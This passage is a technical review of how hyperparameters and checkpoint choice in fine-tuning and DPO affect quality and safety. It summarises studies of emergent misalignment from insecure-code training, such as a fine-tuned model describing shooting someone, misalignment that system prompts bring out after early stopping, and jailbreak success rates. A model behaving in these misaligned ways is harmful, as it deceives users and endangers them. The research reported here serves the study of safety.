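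The source of the preference labels also matters. In ordinary DPO the pairs are fixed, so nothing corrects the policy if it drifts towards responses that nobody has compared. In online DPO, which Raychev and colleagues used to train story-writing policies, a judge model compares new responses from the current policy throughout training. This should make a small β less risky if the judge is reliable on those responses. Their default β was 0.02, and they also tried values from 0.002 to 0.1.

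The choice of judge had a large effect even in runs with the same default β. The policy's gold rating peaked at 961 Elo points with a trained judge that answered directly. With a trained judge of the same size that reasoned first, it peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with an untrained version of the reasoning judge was at 542. A β that is safe with one judge may therefore allow severe over-optimisation with another. These results, too, measure only quality as judged by the gold model.

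Values of β also can't be compared directly between the ordinary DPO loss and its length-normalised versions. In the length-normalised versions, β = 5 has the same effect on two responses of 250 tokens each as β = 0.02 in the ordinary loss. A developer who assumes the ordinary scale would mistake 5 for a very cautious setting.

Of these experiments, the one by Huang and colleagues comes closest to measuring brittle alignment, because it tests whether a model still signals uncertainty on obscure factual questions. But it doesn't include the same measurement on inputs like the preference data, so a failure could reflect either distribution shift or a general loss of calibration. The other experiments measure either quality or how much a reward gain shrinks as the policy's responses change. Their results are good reasons to avoid very small and very large values of β, but they don't show that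 a larger β makes good behaviour more likely to persist when users' prompts change.

A developer can still compare values of β more fairly by plotting each checkpoint's quality against its KL divergence from the reference model. If two values of β give the same curve, they differ only in how fast the policy moves along it, and the developer can use either and stop at the peak. If one curve is higher, that β produces better responses at the same divergence, which the developer could not have learned from the loss or the margin.

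## Learning rate and stopping point in fine-tuning

In preference training, β limits how far a model moves from its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no such coefficient. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, which puts SFT and DPO into one framework, finds that the KL term becomes a constant in ordinary SFT and so does not restrain the policy. This leaves the developer with the learning rate and the stopping point to limit how far the model moves.

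### Choosing a checkpoint when nothing shifts

Even without a distribution shift, picking a stopping point by validation score is harder than it seems. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) fine-tuned open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics or common-sense questions and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps. In the median run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 points of test accuracy, so choosing the checkpoint well seemed worthwhile.

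They then applied three selection rules to each completed run. The first keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the written reference answers. The second, generated accuracy, keeps the checkpoint that generates the most correct answers to the validation questions. The third, checkpoint agreement, works without an answer key by keeping the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all checkpoints of the run. The table shows the difference in accuracy on separate test questions between each rule and keeping the last checkpoint, in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

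| Selection rule | Mathematics, 60 runs | Common sense, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |
| Generated accuracy | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |

Selecting a checkpoint by validation loss gave worse results than keeping the last one, and neither of the other rules was clearly better than keeping the last one. The shortfall from using validation loss varies between models. When Chang and colleagues took 12 of the mathematics runs and selected checkpoints with a larger set of 1,024 validation questions, those chosen by loss scored only 0.10 points worse than the last checkpoints, with an interval from −0.97 to +1.36.

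A larger validation set hardly improves the loss as a way to choose checkpoints. In the mathematics runs, going from 32 examples to about 300 changed its result from −0.75 to −0.70, so the problem is mostly what the loss measures. Suppose two checkpoints answer ten yes-or-no questions. The earlier one gives the right answer a probability of 55% on seven questions and 40% on three. The later one gives it 95% on eight and 2% on two. The later checkpoint gets eight right instead of seven, but its average loss is 0.82 against 0.69 because its two confident mistakes add so much to the total.

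Generated accuracy is the right measure but a noisy one, and here more data did help, raising the figure from −0.31 to +0.01. To show how large the noise is, Chang and colleagues split the test questions in half, kept the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and scored it on both. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it but by only 0.05 points on the other half, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck. Eleven equally good checkpoints would produce an apparent gain of the same size if chance errors gave each score a standard deviation of about 0.84 points.

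The last checkpoint may be hard to beat partly because of the training schedule. The learning rate fell steadily during each run, and only the last checkpoint had been through the whole decline. With a constant learning rate, choosing among checkpoints might help more.

This is fairly encouraging for robustness. If careful selection on familiar questions yields almost no improvement over the last checkpoint, then choosing among the later checkpoints by another criterion, such as their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, need not reduce performance on familiar questions much either.

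### A poor starting point for preference training

When preference training follows SFT, the SFT checkpoint serves as both the starting model and the reference model π₀. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Select Before Use*, show that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is often a bad choice for these roles. They attribute this to SFT rewarding imitation, whereas preference training needs a model that can distinguish better responses from worse ones. Their alternative, RewardRank, estimates how far a candidate checkpoint already agrees with the preference objective, without any training. On Zephyr, a popular public recipe for training chat models, choosing the reference model this way improved the length-adjusted win rate over baselines by up to 67.6% in relative terms, which would take a win rate of 10% to about 17%.

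The exact solution of the penalised objective, given earlier, suggests why the reference model matters. Dividing the solution for one response by the solution for another gives

π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x) = [ π₀(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] · exp( ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) / β )

Suppose that people prefer y⁺ nine times in ten and that β is 1, so that the last factor is 9. If the reference model is equally likely to produce either response, the trained policy is nine times as likely to produce the better one. If the reference model is ten times as likely to produce the worse one, the trained policy is still slightly more likely to produce the worse one. At β = 0.1 the factor is so large that the starting odds would hardly matter, although real training stops well before the odds shift that far. The choice of SFT checkpoint should therefore matter most to developers who use a large β for safety.

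The SFT learning rate also matters. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* reports that just lowering it raised win rates on instruction following by up to six percentage points, a relative gain of 25%. Both results concern quality on ordinary prompts, but they show that a developer who picks the best-scoring model at each stage of a pipeline may not end up with the best final model.

### When emergent misalignment appears in a run

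Schreiber and Goldstein tracked alignment during fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models, ranging from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Each open-model run made one pass through the data in 43 steps, and the researchers saved a checkpoint every few steps.

Each model also had a control, trained the same way on secure code. The controls matter because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein count a model as emergently misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code scores significantly worse than its control.

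To get those scores, they wrote the beginnings of 240 sentences on subjects such as deception, power and violence, and had each model complete each one three times. Another language model rated the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence was about reacting to betrayal by a trusted person. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down and shooting them.

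A separate test measured how insecure the model's code was on held-out coding prompts. The task counts as fully learned when the model's code is as insecure as the final checkpoint's. The next table lists the seven of 23 runs that ended in emergent misalignment. A checkpoint is "safe" if its alignment score is not significantly below the control's.

| Model | Parameters | Seed | Last safe step, out of 40 | Task learned by then |
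|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 100 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 200 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 200 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 100 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 200 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 200 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 200 | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. The figure was above 90% in five of the seven runs, so stopping there would have sacrificed little of that learning.

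OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished GPT-4o model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not choose a checkpoint. Instead, they lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The alignment gap between the insecure-code model and its control shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. They tried only one reduced rate, so a wider search might do better.

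### What the task score would have shown

The first DeepSeek-V3.1 model in the table had learned 93.3% of the coding task by step 8, when its alignment gap was still near zero. Over the remaining steps, its task score rose by the last few per cent while its alignment fell sharply. A developer who looked only at the coding task and chose the checkpoint with the highest score would have kept the last one, which was among the most misaligned.

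With the second seed, the model's code at step 8 was already as insecure as the final checkpoint's. Someone selecting by task score would have had no reason to prefer step 8 to step 40, and would have chosen between an aligned model and a badly misaligned one by habit. Across all runs, the correlation between task progress and the alignment score averaged 0.07.

Stopping as soon as the task score levels off would have avoided misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in the second Qwen3-235B run, which became misaligned after learning three quarters of the task, well before its score leveled off. The other Qwen3-235B run, on the same data, stayed safe for twice as many steps, so a stopping point that is safe for one seed may not be safe for another.

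Developers also can't find the problem by testing a small model first. The alignment gap grew with model size (r = 0.67), and only models above 200 billion parameters were misaligned with both seeds. This correlation depends heavily on a few very large models among the 13, but a pilot run on an 8-billion-parameter model would have shown no problem.

Even a conventional safety test could have missed the change. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the control model. But its accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, was 63.5%, compared with 83.0% for the control.

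These results seem to conflict with *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, which found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Both findings could be right if the early checkpoints write nearly the same insecure code but fit the training examples less closely. Early stopping would then work by fitting the training data slightly less closely, which would make this a case of misspecification. The case is unusual because the training data taught the model to do something harmful. A developer with ordinary data is in the same position as the controls, and the study subtracts the controls' decline.

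### How safe the safe checkpoints were

The definition of a safe checkpoint is generous, because a checkpoint could score more than a point below its control and still count as safe if the difference was not statistically significant. The first run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended 1.34 points below its control, but Schreiber and Goldstein did not count it as misaligned because the result was too noisy (p = 0.205). They did count the two Qwen3-235B runs, which ended 1.02 and 1.21 points below their controls.

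The search procedure adds to this because it favours checkpoints that happened to score well. The researchers started from the last checkpoint and worked backwards until they reached one without a significant gap, then reported that same result as evidence that the checkpoint was safe. In the mathematics runs, reusing the test questions in this way turned a gain of 0.05 points into one of 1.33. Scoring the chosen checkpoints on new sentences would have been a fairer test.

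A second test of alignment, which measured truthfulness, often gave a different stopping point. Truthfulness declined significantly in 13 runs, while scores on the sentence-completion test did so in seven. Only five of the 15 affected runs declined on both. In 11 of the 13 runs, stopping early could prevent the loss of truthfulness, with 99% of the task learned on average. In the other two, truthfulness fell from the start. One of these was the second run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which was safe up to step 36 by the sentence-completion test but only up to step 3 by the truthfulness test, when it had learned 5.9% of the task. A developer who used only the sentence-completion test would therefore have kept a model that had become less truthful.

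Early stopping also failed when the training data were closer to the behaviour being tested. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned on the sentence-completion test. One had no safe checkpoint. For the other 11, the last safe checkpoint came within the first four steps. By then, training loss had completed 38.6% of its total fall on average, and less than 90% in every model. The coding experiments used a different measure of progress, so their percentages are not strictly comparable with these. The test covers harm and safety, which reckless medical advice gets wrong, so a model can hardly learn the task without failing the test.

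Truthfulness was easier to preserve in the medical runs. It declined in seven models. In four of them, stopping early could have prevented the decline while keeping at least 90% of the progress made. In two others, it would have meant giving up more than 10% of the progress. The seventh, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, again had no safe checkpoint.

The most worrying result came when the researchers gave two of the early-stopped models system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) designed to bring out bad behaviour. Under prompts that asked for malicious, evil or insecure behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 52 to 53% for the fully trained model and 21 to 27% for the secure-code control. Early stopping had therefore mostly hidden the misalignment in this model, and the selected checkpoint's alignment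 was brittle.

DeepSeek-V3.1 fared better, and stopping its training early seems to have prevented most of the increase in misalignment. When told to be evil, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the control and 74% for the fully trained model. On prompts that mentioned code, it gave misaligned answers less often than the control.

### Higher learning rates on harmless data

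Most developers fine-tune on harmless data, where the learning rate can greatly affect safety. The earliest detailed figures are in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which describes fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass through the Alpaca instruction data. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model responded to harmful instructions in ways GPT-4 judged highly harmful. Before fine-tuning, this happened 0.3% of the time. The batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each weight update.

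| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 roughly doubled the harm at every batch size. Large individual steps appear to do damage beyond what the model's overall movement explains. A run with a batch size of 128 takes an eighth as many steps as one with a batch size of 16. When the learning rate is summed over all steps, the run with batch size 128 and the higher learning rate had less than a third of the total of the run with batch size 16 and the lower rate, but it was more harmful.

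*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports a similar pattern for harmless examples selected because they weaken safeguards. Harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, found that a lower learning rate, though better for alignment, is mostly not better for the task, so ordinary validation can't be relied on to select it. They fine-tuned three open chat models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, coding and translation, with learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. They measured accuracy on each task and the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe response.

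The higher learning rate increased the safety loss in all three models and on most tasks, and it also gave higher task accuracy on most tasks. Both results come from the same 42 combinations of model, task and learning rate, so a developer who chose between the two rates by task accuracy would usually have chosen the higher one and usually have got the less safe model. This is among the most direct evidence for the third premise in language models. Neither result holds for every task, however, so higher accuracy may not always come with a greater safety loss.

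The model's initial safety also mattered. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B responded unsafely to 65.5% of one set of harmful prompts, compared with 12.75% for Llama-3-8B and 9.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral lost a good deal of safety even at the lower learning rate.

Zhang and colleagues also show that task accuracy is a poor guide to safety when the learning rate stays the same. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B at the higher rate on WinoGrande, a set of common-sense questions, with and without added safety data. The safety data came from BeaverTails, a public collection, and amounted to one example for every hundred task examples.

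| Training data | Task accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 84.6% | 16.5% |
| Task plus random safety examples | 83.6% | 79.2% |
| Task plus safety examples chosen by DataRx | 83.8% | 5.7% |

With 1,267 test questions, each accuracy score has a standard error of about one point, so the three models are about equally accurate on the task. Yet one gives an unsafe response to most harmful prompts and another to about one in 18. Adding random safety examples made the model far less safe, probably because the collection is noisy. DataRx, the paper's method, picks examples where the reference answer is a much clearer refusal than the model's own answer. A developer who added safety data and checked only task accuracy could not tell whether they had the model trained with random examples or the one trained with DataRx's selection.

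### Do good settings remove the trade-off?

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor optimisation settings cause most of the safety loss, and that developers can avoid this loss without giving up performance. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the Dolly instruction data and varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and number of gradient accumulation steps. At lower learning rates, they trained for longer to make up for the smaller steps.

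Switching from the default settings to the best ones lowered the attack success rate from 16.0% to 4.6% and raised the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of chat quality, from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, the attack success rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the MT-Bench score also fell slightly, from 4.98 to 4.67. Just ten examples from another dataset, which trains the model to be absolutely obedient, raised the attack success rate to 45.8%. Better settings reduced it to zero, but both models scored 3.03 on MT-Bench, so the scores could not be used to distinguish them.

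They suggest that safety is simply more fragile than general ability. When they added random noise to the parameters of the original model, safety disappeared at a noise level where quality was declining only slowly. Put simply, let d be the distance that the parameters have moved, and suppose that the loss on ordinary prompts rises by a · d² and the loss on harmful prompts by b · d², with b much larger than a. A developer who can't detect a change smaller than ε on ordinary prompts will accept any model with d² up to ε / a. The loss on harmful prompts may by then have risen by

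ε · b / a

If safety is 20 times as sensitive as validation performance, the hidden damage to safety can be 20 times the smallest change that validation can detect. This is another case of underspecification, in which the learning rate determines how far the model moves within the range that validation permits.

The tuned settings lowered scores on complex but harmless prompts, a drawback that MT-Bench does not show. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama scored 80.5 on these prompts with default settings and 74.8 with the tuned ones. Qwen2.5-3B's score fell by nine points and Phi-3's by five. Some of the gain in safety may therefore come from models refusing more prompts of every kind. All three models did better on truthfulness with the tuned settings.

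The improvement was also smaller on harder tests. For Qwen, better settings cut the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 63.5% to 13.3%, but the rate on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) fell only from 83.1% to 66.7%. Kim and colleagues also propose a method that blends the model's earlier parameters into each update. It reduced Qwen's rate on plain requests to 3.1%, but the rate on jailbreaks was still 70.6%. A developer who chose settings by their results on plain requests would greatly overestimate either model's safety.

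Zhang and colleagues found a conflict between task accuracy and safety where Kim and colleagues found little, and the length of training may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained for one pass at both learning rates, so the model also learned less at the lower rate. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and normally needs a higher rate than training the whole model. Chang and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the whole model. Longer training at the lower rate might have matched the higher rate's task accuracy with less loss of safety. Testing this would require training at each rate until task accuracy was equal and then comparing safety.

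The tasks also differed. Llama-2-7B-Chat could already chat before Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it, so a higher learning rate could do little to improve its MT-Bench score. A model has more to learn from mathematics and medical questions, so larger steps help more. Good settings may well remove the trade-off for general instruction data but only reduce it for specialised tasks.

Longer fine-tuning on harmless data at a low learning rate did not make models less safe. Kim and colleagues found that, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, more passes through Dolly reduced the attack success rate from 15.6% to 8.6% with no loss of quality. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the attack success rate stayed high. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, the rate of highly harmful responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat was 16.1% after one pass through Alpaca, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five. For GPT-3.5 Turbo,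 the rate fell from 31.8% after one pass to 23.0% after five.

On harmless data, most of the damage to safety comes early, and some of it may reverse with further training. Emergent misalignment from insecure code came after most of the task was learned, though those runs lasted only 43 steps, while one pass through Alpaca takes several hundred even with a batch size of 128. Stopping early is therefore good advice for the insecure-code problem but possibly bad advice for harmless data, and a developer who doesn't know which problem they have needs to measure safety at several checkpoints. They would also need more than one run per setting to compare settings with similar results, because the seed alone can move a harmfulness score by several points.

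Ordinary validation might still miss the good settings. Kim and colleagues could see which settings were safe because they plotted each run's quality against its attack success rate. Judged on quality alone, many of those runs would have looked about equally good. Similarly, developers needed the scores they cared about to rank the candidates in the grid of DPO settings.

Changing the data can matter more than any of these settings. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on ORCA, a third instruction dataset, the attack success rate was at most 0.2%, and quality was at least as good as with Dolly. They found that ORCA resembled safety data more than the other datasets did, but the similarity was so slight that it probably doesn't explain the result.

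The learning rate still matters when fine-tuning includes safety data. According to *AsFT* (2025), two defences that rely on such data worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and harmful responses increased rapidly outside it. The paper's method, which restricts the directions in which fine-tuning can move the parameters, kept harmful responses low over a wider range. A developer who raises the learning rate to improve task accuracy after testing a defence has to test the defence again.

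## Selecting on shifted data, disagreement and other signals

Scores on the fine-tuning task often failed to separate safe candidates from unsafe ones, so developers need other evidence. They can score candidates on shifted data, measure how far models agree with each other, average the weights of several candidates, or examine the models' internals. These methods have to improve on the default of choosing by in-distribution validation score, which is often only slightly wrong. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) re-examined six hyperparameter searches. In five of them, the setting with the best in-distribution validation score was not the best on every shifted test set. But the losses were small, and when settings are nearly tied, a different one will often score best on some test set by chance.

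### Leaving out whole data sources

Leave-one-domain-out validation, one of the rules in DomainBed, also works for text if the training prompts come from several datasets. It assumes that future inputs will differ from the training data about as much as the datasets differ from each other, and it requires one training run per dataset for each setting the developer compares.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin applied this test to linear classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and merged two datasets that were closely related. The table compares AUROC scores from ordinary cross-validation, in which training and test prompts come from the same datasets, with scores from leaving out one dataset at a time.

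| Language model | Ordinary cross-validation | One dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the two methods differed by 8.4 points. Ordinary validation also gets part of the ranking wrong, putting both Qwen classifiers slightly ahead of the Llama one, which does much better than either on unfamiliar datasets.

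Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a classifier that recognises the source of such a prompt can label it correctly without learning anything about attacks. Recognising the source is easy, since another classifier trained to do it was right 96.6% of the time. This doesn't fully explain the gap, which was 12.5 points among the datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, after Fomin excluded one that is 95% malicious.

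Fomin tried seven standard remedies, but none closed the gap. They changed performance on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The average over datasets also hid large trade-offs. Reading the activations at a different token raised accuracy on one left-out dataset from 43% to 65%, while on another, accuracy was either 71% or 29% depending on the token. A developer who chose the token by average score would trade one kind of protection for another without noticing.

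The study shows how badly ordinary validation can overestimate a safety classifier. It doesn't show that choosing by the left-out score gives a better one, and in DomainBed the same rule chose slightly worse models than ID validation. A linear classifier trains in minutes, so 17 runs are practical, but most developers wouldn't have the compute to fine-tune a large policy 17 times for every setting.

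### Tuning on a small shifted set

It takes less compute to train on all the sources and choose the settings with a small labelled set from a different distribution. *AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) automated this for image models. Its search program picks a learning rate, a weight decay, a seed and a mixture of nine loss terms, fine-tunes the model for as few as ten steps, and scores it on up to 1,000 shifted examples. After up to 500 such trials, the developer fine-tunes in full with the best settings. Because the trials are so short, the search adds at most 5% to the compute of one ordinary fine-tuning run on most of the benchmarks.

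On wildlife photographs from new locations, ordinary fine-tuning had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 35.0. AutoFT scored 38.3 when it tuned on shifted photographs but only 35.8 when it tuned on ID ones, so most of the gain came from the shifted set rather than from the wider search. The ID score was lower, however, at 51.0 instead of 52.3. With only 200 shifted examples, AutoFT scored 37.2, and using more than 1,000 brought no further gain.

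The method assumes that the shift in the tuning set resembles the shift the model will face later. To see how much the choice of tuning set matters, Choi and colleagues tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier on 100 images from each of five sources. They then tested it on other images from CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newly collected versions of the dataset.

| Source of the 100 tuning images | Accuracy on the shifted test images (%) |
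|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (ID validation) | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 94.8 |
| CINIC, a related dataset | 94.5 |
| No search, ordinary fine-tuning | 93.6 |

Tuning on two of the four shifted sets worked less well than tuning on ID validation data, even though one of them, CIFAR-10.1, supplied part of the test data. With only 100 images per set, noise may explain much of the difference, but the result still doesn't support tuning on whatever shifted data are available. The settings also didn't transfer well between datasets. When Choi and colleagues tuned the mixture of losses on satellite images and used it on the wildlife photographs, the score was 35.5, hardly better than ordinary fine-tuning.

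AutoFT was tested only on images. *SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) automatically builds shifted validation sets for language models. One model extracts the concepts and reasoning patterns behind a group of benchmark questions. A search tool finds web text about these concepts and patterns, a second model discards irrelevant passages, and another rewrites the rest as new explanations, questions and solutions. The developer then measures a candidate model's loss on these texts, which requires no further training or benchmark runs.

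This loss tracked benchmark performance across models with different architectures and training data, while ordinary validation loss did not. When Sun and colleagues switched the training data partway through a run, the new loss kept the same relation to benchmark performance, but ordinary loss did not. The predictions had a mean squared error of 0.0015, or a typical error of about four points. That is accurate enough to compare very different models, but probably not to rank neighbouring checkpoints.

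The new texts also come from the benchmarks they are meant to predict, which measure knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning. An alignment version would need texts to which a well-behaved model assigns a high probability and a badly behaved one doesn't. Those seem harder to write, because a model can assign a high probability to a description of good behaviour and still behave badly.

### Why one shifted set is not enough

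A candidate that does unusually well on one shifted set may do badly on the next. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned language models from two families, OPT and OLMo 2, to judge whether one sentence entails another. They tested checkpoints from each run on seven shifted datasets. Since a checkpoint with a better ID score tends to do better everywhere, they first removed that effect. For each dataset d, they fitted a curve f_d that predicts the score on d from the ID score, and calculated the residual

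e_d = (score on d) − f_d(ID score)

They then correlated the residuals for each pair of datasets. A positive correlation means that checkpoints that do better than expected on one dataset tend to do so on the other. This correlation is what matters to a developer whose candidates have similar ID scores.

The correlations followed no consistent pattern. The same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and neither model size nor the training dataset explained the difference. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so some of the strong correlations may be due to chance. Boglioni and colleagues also give an example that doesn't depend on correlations. The largest OPT model, trained on one entailment dataset and selected by ID score, was right 86.0% of the time on a second dataset and 49.7% on a third, where guessing would give 50%.

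All of these experiments were on entailment, so other tasks may behave more regularly. Until someone shows that they do, using several different kinds of shifted sets is safer.

### A worked example with invented scores

A developer with several shifted sets has to decide how to combine the scores from them. In the invented example below, there are four candidates, and each score is the percentage of 300 prompts on which the candidate behaves as intended.

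| Candidate | ID | Other languages | Long conversations | Tool use | Mean of shifted sets | Worst shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 80 | 78 | 52 | 70 | 52 |
| B | 92 | 88 | 86 | 66 | 80 | 66 |
| C | 90 | 79 | 77 | 75 | 77 | 75 |
| D | 81 | 78 | 80 | 79 | 79 | 78 |

A has the highest ID validation score but fails on almost half of the tool-use prompts. B has the highest mean score across the shifted sets. D has the best worst-case score on those sets, but it does much worse than the others on ordinary prompts, which may be most of what users send. A developer who requires an ID score of at least 88 and then takes the best worst-case score among the remaining models would choose C.

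The choice between B and C depends on what the developer expects after release. B averages nine points better than C on the first two shifted sets but is nine points worse on tool use. If every failure is equally harmful, C is better only if tool use makes up more than half of the shifted inputs. If the three kinds of input are equally common, C is better only if a failure in tool use is more than twice as harmful as a failure elsewhere. That could easily be true, since a model with tools can delete files or send messages.

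Next comes the noise. A score p measured on n independent prompts has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

which is about 2.3 points at 80% on 300 prompts. If two candidates have true scores of 82% and 80% and their errors are unrelated, the worse one will come out ahead about a quarter of the time. Getting the standard error down to one point takes 1,600 prompts. Testing both candidates on the same prompts helps if they tend to fail on the same ones, because the shared luck cancels.

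In the table, B leads D by one point on the mean, with a standard error of about 1.9, so choosing between them on that basis is close to random. The same is true of choosing A over B for its two-point lead on ID score. C leads B by nine points on tool use, which is about 2.4 standard errors, so that difference is probably real.

The worst score is also biased downwards, and the bias grows with the number of sets, so all candidates should be tested on the same sets. C's three shifted scores of 79, 77 and 75 vary about as much as they would by chance if its true score were 77% on every set, so the 75 is little evidence of a weakness in tool use. Noise also affects the floor, since a candidate with a true ID score of 90% would fall below 88% on about one in ten sets of 300 prompts.

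Finally, the winner's score is partly luck, as it is in ID validation. If 20 candidates all have a true score of 80% and independent errors, the best of them will score about 84% on 300 prompts, so the developer needs another shifted set for the final estimate. Selection may distort the ranking less than the score. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) deliberately tuned models on the test data, which typically raised accuracy by about 0.6 to 1.6 points but did not change which model came first on any of five benchmarks.

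Developers can check how stable a choice is by repeatedly redrawing the test prompts at random, with replacement, and counting how often each candidate wins. Xu, Li and Salas (2026), in *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking*, use this method for models that answer questions about images. They send close cases to further comparisons and, if necessary, to human raters. They also propose a score that penalises a bad tail within a single test set:

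S = P₅₀ − β_t · (P₅₀ − P₂₀) + γ · (P₈₀ − P₅₀)

P₂₀, P₅₀ and P₈₀ are the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of a checkpoint's scores, and β_t (unrelated to the β of preference training) sets the penalty for poor responses. Even this score does not measure how bad the worst 20% of responses are, so it would not detect a rare but dangerous failure.

When Xu and colleagues evaluated checkpoints on different random subsets of their data, the order of a pair reversed 32.5% of the time. After they removed images whose text even people couldn't read, the figure fell to 11.2%. Removing these images makes sense for comparing checkpoints, because nobody can grade an answer about unreadable text. But the test becomes more reliable partly because it leaves out some of the distribution shift. Users will send unreadable images too, and a model that makes up an answer to them is misbehaving.

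Some differences between training and future inputs may not show up in any of the datasets a developer has. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) divides a shift into an observed part, which standard methods can adjust for, and an unobserved part, which they can't. Lin et al. assume a strength for the unobserved part and calculate a bound on how badly a model could do. A developer could then choose the candidate with the best bound. In their experiments, training with these bounds improved true out-of-distribution performance over standard adjustments. But the strength is hard to choose, because developers can estimate it only if they have labels from the new distribution.

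### Agreement between models

Labels are often the expensive part. A developer may have plenty of new inputs, such as prompts from a trial release, but no record of the right responses. Consensus selection uses these inputs by keeping the candidate that agrees most often with the others. Suppose that the task is a yes-or-no question and that candidates i and j have accuracies a_i and a_j and make independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

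a_i · a_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j) = ½ + 2(a_i − ½)(a_j − ½)

If the other candidates are better than chance on average, a more accurate candidate agrees with them more often, so choosing the one that agrees most with the rest selects the best without labels.

This worked well in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), which compares pretrained networks for classifying blood cells when the images come from new equipment. A network's agreement with the others correlated at 0.88 with its true score on the new images, while its accuracy on the original images correlated at only 0.27. Choosing by agreement fell 0.051 short of the best choice, compared with 0.235 for choosing by original accuracy.

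These results come from samples in which every cell type was equally common. Some types are much rarer in a clinic, and the researchers did not test agreement under those conditions. They did test another label-free signal, the average uncertainty of a network's predictions, which failed consistently when the mix of cell types changed. They conclude that reliable selection without labels is still an open problem under such changes.

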